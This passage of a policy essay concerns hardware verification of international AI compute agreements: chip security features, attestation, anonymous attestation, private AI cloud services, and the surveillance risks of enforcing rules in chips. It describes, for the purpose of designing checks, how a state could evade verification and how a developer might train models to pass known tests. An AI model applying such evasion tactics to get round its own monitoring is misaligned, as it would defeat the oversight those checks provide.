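| Declared jobs followed the rules | Declare a forbidden job and hope that B overlooks it | Test the models, data and code on protected computers |
| Known data centres did nothing else | Run undeclared jobs on some of the chips | Compare network traffic and power use with the declared work |
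| No unknown data centres exist | Send chips to a secret site | Track chips from the factory, interview staff and gather intelligence |

Their report describes six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four rows, so the others would provide backup if one failed. The three that rely on people could start soonest. The technology for the other three still needs considerable research, and A could probably get around it today.

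Measurements from outside the chip also leave a margin of error. If B's power meters could not rule out that A was using 5% of its chips, or 500, for something else, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. As models need less computing to reach a given ability, the same margin allows more dangerous work.

Cankaya suggests an additional check on known machines. B fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it and times the answers. Ordinary memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even a very fast solid-state drive takes a few thousand. If A had kept a secret model in memory, some of B's data would have to be stored elsewhere and would arrive late. Filling the memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes. Researchers have not yet shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's across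 a data-centre network.

The low-trust design is not meant to find secret sites. One reader of the draft objected that it therefore needs a reliable way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that the problem is very important but considers it more political than technical. Besides the registers and inspections proposed for flexHEG, B could look for unexplained electricity use or recruit informants. AI development has involved many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The number of potential informants may fall as AI systems take over more of the work.

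A will choose the method of cheating that B is least likely to discover. Even if audits exposed cheating at known sites 99% of the time, A would still gain by using a secret site that B had only a 30% chance of finding in time.

### False alarms and blame

B cannot tell from a failed check alone whether A cheated, the audit software was wrong, or a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory. If B treats every failure as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if B routinely accepts excuses, A can cheat and blame a malfunction.

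Suppose B checks 3,200 requests a day and its equipment wrongly flags one honest request in 10,000. B then gets about 117 false alarms a year. If A handles 17 billion requests a day and 170,000 of them are forbidden, its cheating adds about 12 alarms a year. The number of false alarms could easily vary by that much from year to year.

B could investigate each alarm. If a random hardware fault caused it, the alarm is unlikely to recur when B repeats the check. But deciding whether a conversation helped someone plan a cyberattack takes judgement, much of which Cankaya would leave to AI inspectors. An inspector that misreads an innocent conversation once may misread it every time. A critic of the draft pointed out that a cheat could therefore keep its violations within the usual level of false alarms and wait for B to start ignoring them.

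Cankaya proposes measuring the normal error rate before the agreement starts and settling in advance how an investigation will proceed, but leaves the procedure for later work. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating steps. B could ask for an explanation, investigate one incident, demand more intrusive checks at one site, require A to pause a cluster, and finally impose a partial penalty.

After B confirms a violation, it may still not know whether A's government was responsible or a company acted alone. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own machines or in their own territory, since they should usually notice them before a foreign inspector does. B would have some reason to believe that the company had acted alone if A's government reported it first, while a failure to report the violation before B found it would count against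 A.

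## What must the hardware keep private, and whom could it be used to watch?

To investigate a failed check, a state has to look more closely at its rival's computing, and it may learn things unrelated to the agreement. Checks on companies and individuals carry the same risk. A party that expects to lose more from exposure than it gains from cooperation will refuse to be checked. A government that controls the checks may also use them to watch people who never agreed to be checked.

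### What a successful check can reveal

| Whose secrets | What they want to hide | What a check may reveal even when the hardware works |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | Their prompts, the replies and their identity | When they used a service and how much they wrote |
| AI companies | Model weights, code and training data | How many chips they have, which software they run and when they are busy |
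| States | Military work, including where and when it happens | Where machines are, and a sudden rise in activity before an operation |

Encryption hides a message's content but not its timing or length. Gloria Z warns that anyone who can match the timing and size of known requests to a machine's traffic may be able to identify its users. If a phone sends 2,100 bytes just after 14:03 and a server receives 2,100 bytes a moment later, an observer can connect the two without decrypting anything.

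A relay makes this harder if it collects 100 requests, pads them to the same length and forwards them together. The observer then has a 1% chance of guessing which request came from a particular person. But this protection soon fails if the observer can tell that two requests in different batches came from the same person, perhaps because they continue one conversation. With a million users sending at random times, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the other 99 people in the first batch is also in the second, so the observer can usually identify the sender as the only person in both. A private service therefore has to stop anyone from linking a person's requests together.

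Some measurements that would help a verifier can also leak secrets. Processors have performance counters that count various kinds of operations. Gloria Z notes that a verifier could compare these counts with the work an owner has declared, but that an attack called CounterSEVeillance has used such counters to recover secrets from TEEs.

### A budget for answers

A check that returns only yes or no reveals at most one bit. A verifier that runs n such checks can receive at most 2ⁿ different sequences of answers, so the answers reveal at most n bits in total. This holds even if the verifier chooses each check after seeing the earlier answers.

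The protection this gives depends on the size of the secret. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so extracting it at one yes-or-no answer per second would take about 250,000 years. Finding out which of a million users wrote a message takes only 20 answers, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Twenty answers would also locate a submarine to within a square kilometre in an area 1,000 kilometres on each side, and one answer would reveal whether a missile unit is on alert.

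The limit of n bits also assumes that the verifier sees only "yes" or "no". If the prover may also refuse to answer, 100 questions can reveal up to 158 bits. If the verifier can distinguish 1,000 arrival times, each answer can carry about ten extra bits. Answers should therefore arrive on a fixed schedule, and refusals should count towards the budget.

Routine checks usually reveal much less than the maximum. If 1% of checks fail, each result reveals only about 0.08 bits on average, because the verifier could already have guessed it. But a hostile verifier would choose questions with less predictable answers, so the prover should set its budget by the maximum. The budget also has to cover all the verifiers who might share answers, because five verifiers with 20 answers each can learn as much as one verifier with 100.

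Combining results before they leave the building uses less of the budget. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early account of flexHEG, describes chips that produce signed receipts for their work and then merge them into a single statement, such as that a group of chips did no AI work that month. For 1,000 chips, a single monthly statement would give 12 answers a year, while a daily verdict on each chip would give 365,000. However, a failed monthly check would not show which chip had caused the problem.

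The same report proposes keeping tests secret from the AI developer, so that the developer cannot train a model to pass them. A secure processor would run the test on the model and release only "pass" or "fail". But a developer who cannot read the test cannot be sure what it measures. A dishonest tester could learn a particular bit of the weights by writing a test that returns "pass" only when that bit is 1. Limiting the number of tests limits how much of the weights could leak this way. The tester could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the test beforehand, so that a person both sides trust could inspect it later.

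### Proving that a chip is genuine without identifying it

An attestation can also reveal which machine produced it. Suppose someone's AI agent runs on a home computer and deals with both an insurer and a medical laboratory. If the computer signs its attestations to both with the same key, the insurer and the laboratory can compare records and discover that they share a customer.

Giving every chip the same key would prevent this. But anyone who extracted the key from one chip could then impersonate all of them, and the maker could not cancel it without disabling every honest chip. An intermediary could issue a new key for each deal, but it would know which keys belonged to the same machine. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004) found a way to avoid both problems in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted it for its security chips:

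1. The chip generates a secret number, f, which never leaves it.
2. The chip proves to an issuer, typically its maker, that it is genuine. The issuer signs f without seeing it, a technique known as a blind signature.
3. When a verifier requests a report, the chip keeps that signature hidden. Instead, it gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid signature on some secret number. It ties the proof to the measurement and the verifier's nonce.
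4. The verifier checks the proof with the issuer's public key, which is the same for every chip. The verifier learns that a genuine chip made the report, but neither it nor the issuer can tell which one.
5. The chip also sends a pseudonym, which is the remainder after dividing bᶠ by a large prime number p. The chip proves that this is the same f as before. Both sides know b and p.

The choice of b determines who can link two reports. As a toy example, let p be 23 and f be 6. If the insurer uses b = 5 and the laboratory uses b = 7, the chip's pseudonyms are 8 and 4. The insurer recognises a returning customer because it sees 8 every time, but it cannot connect 8 with the laboratory's 4. If b changes at random for each report, even the insurer cannot recognise the customer. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can practically calculate f from a pseudonym.

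A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do that calculation and link pseudonyms recorded years earlier. Some experts see a significant chance that such machines will appear between 2029 and 2031, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum* (2026).

Anonymity also makes it harder to exclude a broken chip. If someone extracts f and publishes it, verifiers can calculate the matching pseudonyms and reject them, but they cannot do this if the thief keeps f secret. The insurer might still notice one "computer" making thousands of deals at once if b is fixed, but not if b is random. Intel developed a variant that lets verifiers blacklist a suspicious report without knowing the f behind it. Every honest chip then has to prove that it did not produce any report on the list, which takes longer as the list grows.

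Full anonymity would not suit an agreement that limits the number of chips, because one chip could answer 10,000 times. The verifier could instead set one value of b for each monthly inspection. Each chip would then have one pseudonym that month, so an owner would need 10,000 chips to produce 10,000 pseudonyms. The pseudonyms would change the next month, so the verifier could not follow a chip over time. But this method counts keys rather than chips, so an owner who had extracted keys could still answer for chips that were elsewhere.

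### How Apple tries to avoid singling out a user

The operator of an AI service might send one person's requests to a machine it had tampered with, while everyone else's went to honest machines. Gloria Z uses the term non-targetability for protection against this. Apple made it a requirement for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a customer's phone or computer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes how a request travels:

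1. The phone contacts the service through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple's servers. A blind-signed credential that works only once shows that the customer may use the service, without naming them.
2. Apple's system offers the phone a small group of servers. It makes this choice without knowing who the customer is.
3. The phone checks each server's attestation and confirms that its software appears in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.
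4. A server answers and deletes the data. Administrators have no general way to log in and watch it work.

The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* that the servers keep no long-term data and that each new connection goes to a different random server. Suppose an attacker controls one server out of 1,000, and each request goes to a random server. The attacker has a 0.1% chance of reading a given request from a chosen person, and an even chance of reading at least one after that person has sent about 693. To have a 90% chance of reading the next request, the attacker would have to control 900 servers.

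Random routing offers no protection if Apple installs spying software on every server, but the public log makes this hard to do secretly. Such a log usually stores hashes in a tree. With four software releases, A to D, the operator hashes each release, combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another, then combines these two into a single root hash. To prove that B is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D. The phone uses them with the hash of B to recalculate the root and checks that it matches the log's root. A proof for a log of a million releases needs only about 20 hashes.

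An operator could still show one person a false log, so outside organisations need to compare the roots that different users receive. Even with an honest log, as in WhatsApp's case, researchers may discover malicious software only after it has run for a while.

Meta launched a comparable service, Incognito Chat, in May 2026. It runs on the same Private Processing system that Trail of Bits audited for WhatsApp. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), Meta's main promises are that nobody else can read the chats, that the system forgets them when the user leaves, and that web searches are not linked to the user's identity. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* adds that requests are routed anonymously but that outsiders can still check the system only partially.

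| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the secure chips | Apple | Other companies, including AMD |
| Who makes the software that checks the attestation | Apple | Meta |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Cloudflare |
| How it hides the user's identity | Outside relay and anonymous credentials | Outside relay and anonymous credentials |
| What it keeps after a chat | Nothing | Nothing, in Incognito Chat |

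Apple's customers rely mostly on one company, while Meta's users rely on several, which makes it harder for Meta to cheat alone but gives an attacker more places to look for a weakness. In both cases, the company that runs the service also writes the software on the user's device, so a malicious update could skip the checks.

Keeping no data also protects users from legal demands. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes how OpenAI was compelled to hand over 20 million user chats in a lawsuit with the New York Times. A company that cannot read or store chats has no chats to hand over. A court could order the company to change its software, but users' devices would not accept the new version until it appeared in the log. An order that also covered the log, or the software on the devices, might remain secret.

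### Is this private enough for encrypted messages?

In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the participants' devices have the keys, which provides a mathematical guarantee that the messaging company cannot read what people send. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, explain why AI features make this guarantee less clear. AI that runs entirely on a phone raises fewer concerns, but some features need a company's servers. As the title indicates, they do not think TEEs have resolved the conflict.

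Other critics agree. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* concludes that TEEs cannot match the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, notes that users need confidentiality, the expected software and attestation all at once. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, by the same writer as the ACLU's article, calls the foundations of such systems shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself, and recommends running the AI on the user's own device.

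The recent attacks on server chips support this view. But whether a TEE improves privacy also depends on what people would do otherwise. It protects someone who would have pasted a message into an ordinary chatbot, but reduces privacy for someone whose messages would have stayed on their phone. In a group chat, one person's request for a summary can send everyone else's messages to a server. EFF wants AI features built into devices to have no access to encrypted conversations unless users opt in, but one member's consent does not cover the others.

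Attestation cannot answer the broader question Green raises in the essay, which is whether AI systems that will read and summarise most of a person's private life will work for that person at all.

### The dispute over trusted computing

Programmers had a similar argument in the early 2000s, when companies planned to put attestation chips in personal computers. Stallman (2002), the founder of the free software movement, warned in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that such machines would obey software companies instead of their owners. Anderson (2003), a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *"Trusted Computing" Frequently Asked Questions* that a word processor could encrypt documents so that only approved programs could open them, which would make it expensive to switch to a competitor. He added that controls meant to prevent piracy might also be used for censorship, because they could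 let someone delete documents remotely.

EFF's Seth Schoen took a more limited position in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). He thought that most of the new features, such as isolating programs from one another, could help owners protect themselves, but he objected to attestation to outsiders. A bank, for example, could use it to refuse customers who used an unapproved browser, even if the browser was secure.

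Schoen's solution was owner override, which would let an owner who was physically present tell the chip to sign a report describing any software they chose. The bank's customer could then claim to be using the approved browser. Owners could still use the chip to detect whether a hacker had changed their software, because the hacker could not activate the override remotely.

Owner override would also make attestation useless for the agreements discussed so far. If B can sign a report for any program, B can deviate without being detected, so both players defect. An owner who can use the override to lie to a bank can also use it to lie to a treaty partner, because no chip can distinguish justified lies from unjustified ones.

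A less drastic safeguard is to allow owners to refuse to attest, but not to attest falsely. Whether this protects them depends on what happens when they refuse. In 2023, engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website request evidence about a visitor's device and software, signed by an outside attester such as the maker of the operating system. The engineers wanted to help websites detect fraud and automated visitors.

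Critics, including the browser makers Mozilla and Brave, feared that websites would shut out people with unapproved software. Attestation would have been voluntary, but people who refused could have lost access to much of the web. EFF argued again for owner override that August in *Your Computer Should Say What You Tell It To Say*. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and pursued a narrower version for media inside Android apps.

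The proposal considered a safeguard called a holdback, in which browsers would randomly withhold the evidence from a small share of requests. If that share were 5%, a website that rejected everyone without evidence would lose 5% of its honest visitors, which might deter it from requiring attestation. In an agreement between states, however, a cheating state could withhold up to 5% of its reports and blame the holdback.

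### When the rules themselves are the danger

FlexHEG raises this dispute again for AI chips, because its guarantee processor is designed to enforce rules that nobody has written yet. Suppose an agreement requires chips to run every reply from an AI model through a classifier that blocks instructions for making nerve agents. A government could replace the classifier's weights with ones trained to recognise criticism of its leaders, and the processor would enforce the new rule just as reliably. Publishing the code would not reveal the change, and even publishing the weights might not make its purpose clear.

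Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanisms could make mass surveillance and control more efficient, but they give two main reasons for thinking the danger is limited. First, the mechanisms would be in powerful data-centre chips rather than personal devices, so they would be of little use for controlling ordinary political activity. Second, a determined government could already achieve much the same result by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy AI chips and ordering them to monitor their customers.

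The first reason is weaker now that people discuss private matters with AI systems that run in data centres. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reports the views of Moxie Marlinspike, who built the messaging app Signal. Marlinspike says AI companies score everything their users do for signs of misuse and send the worst cases to human reviewers. He thinks this is becoming the largest and most efficient surveillance system in history. He would prefer to watch the models, using small specialised models that each detect one kind of bad behaviour. (Marlinspike runs a private AI chat service, so he has a commercial interest in the question.)

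FlexHEG could make an existing power easier to use, although the second reason shows that it would not create an entirely new one. Monitoring through cloud companies requires their cooperation, and some employees may refuse or talk to journalists. Monitoring through a rule inside the chip would need fewer people and would also reach organisations that run AI on their own servers.

Gloria Z suggests a way to enforce rules against misuse without letting people read conversations. An attested service could send every request through a safety filter and pass suspicious ones to a second private AI system, which would decide what to do. A separate identity checker could prove that a user was old enough without revealing who they were. This design would protect users from curious employees, but whoever chose the filter would still decide what counted as suspicious.

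The power to license chips is a more direct threat. Aarne and Petrie warn that if each chip needed a licence from the local government, that government could turn off the chips of particular users. They describe an alternative in which chips work only near an approved server. The government could then control where chips worked, but it could not turn off one chip and leave another running in the same place. It might still be able to shut down all the chips in a region.

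Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc of states the ability to disable much of the others' AI computing. A state that was falling behind could use the threat to press its rivals to slow down or share their technology. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the restrictions could also use this ability as a weapon.

### How far the safeguards would bind a government

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What a government that controlled both chips and rules could still do |
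|---|---|---|
| Only data-centre AI chips have the device | Controlling phones and home computers | Monitor conversations with AI services that run on those chips |
| Open designs and software | Hiding functions in the hardware or code | Impose an oppressive rule openly, or hide its purpose in a classifier's weights |
| Approval by several parties | Changing the rules alone | Take control of enough signing keys |
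| A permanent baseline that allows small computations | Shutting down existing chips completely | Block everything larger, and leave the baseline out of new chips |
| The owner reviews everything the device sends | Collecting information secretly | Order the owner to send it |

Requiring approval from several parties is the strongest of these safeguards when the parties have opposing interests. If the United States and China each held a key, neither could easily use the rules against the other. But five agencies that all answer to one president are in practice a single party. Even an international group mainly protects its members from each other. If every member government wanted to suppress the same kind of speech, they could all sign the rule, and the people it affected would have no key to block it with.

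Petrie and colleagues also promise that flexHEG would never "phone home" without the owner's permission. Its chips could work without an internet connection, and owners could review whatever left the device. Aarne and Petrie add that an owner could refuse an illegal demand for verification. Yet the earlier report also describes a rule that would block a developer from using a model until a regulator confirmed receiving certain information. The developer could see exactly what the regulator wanted, but could not use the model if it refused.

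Another suggestion is to let owners decline updates, but to stop newer devices from sending advanced models to outdated ones. This would leave owners with a real choice, but Petrie and colleagues are unsure whether it would persuade enough of them to update. Aarne and Petrie would also like the first set of rules to limit what later ones could contain, but they doubt that this is feasible because it is hard to define in code whether a rule treats every state fairly.

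Their broader defence is that governments would adopt flexHEG only if they believed AI was about as dangerous as nuclear technology. Governments that believed this would monitor AI anyway, and hardware could do so less intrusively than inspectors and reporting requirements. This is a good argument if the hardware replaces those methods. But in the early versions the two researchers consider realistic, it would add to them, since states would still need chip registers, inspections and intelligence work.

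### Which limits need a law

Engineers can limit how many bits a check releases, when it releases them and how many keys a rule change needs. They can also leave the device out of personal computers and build a permanent baseline into a chip. These limits still hold after a change of government, at least for existing chips that nobody has broken into.

Hardware cannot distinguish legitimate rules from illegitimate ones, because a classifier that detects weapons instructions is the same kind of program as one that detects political dissent. Nor can it stop officials from punishing people who refuse to attest, combining answers that different agencies collected, or requiring a more intrusive chip next year. Those limits have to come from law, with courts that can enforce them against the government. Petrie and colleagues suggest legal and perhaps constitutional limits on flexHEG rules. A government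 that controls its courts could ignore such limits, so the main protection there would be to keep it from controlling the enforcement hardware.

Attestation could also help enforce these laws. Gloria Z points out that an auditor could use it to check that a government was not misusing AI for surveillance. For example, a court might approve one version of a police system that could search only the records named in a warrant, then require every server to attest that it is running that version. Since the reports would cover only declared servers, the law would also have to ban searches on undeclared servers and give inspectors the right to look for such servers.
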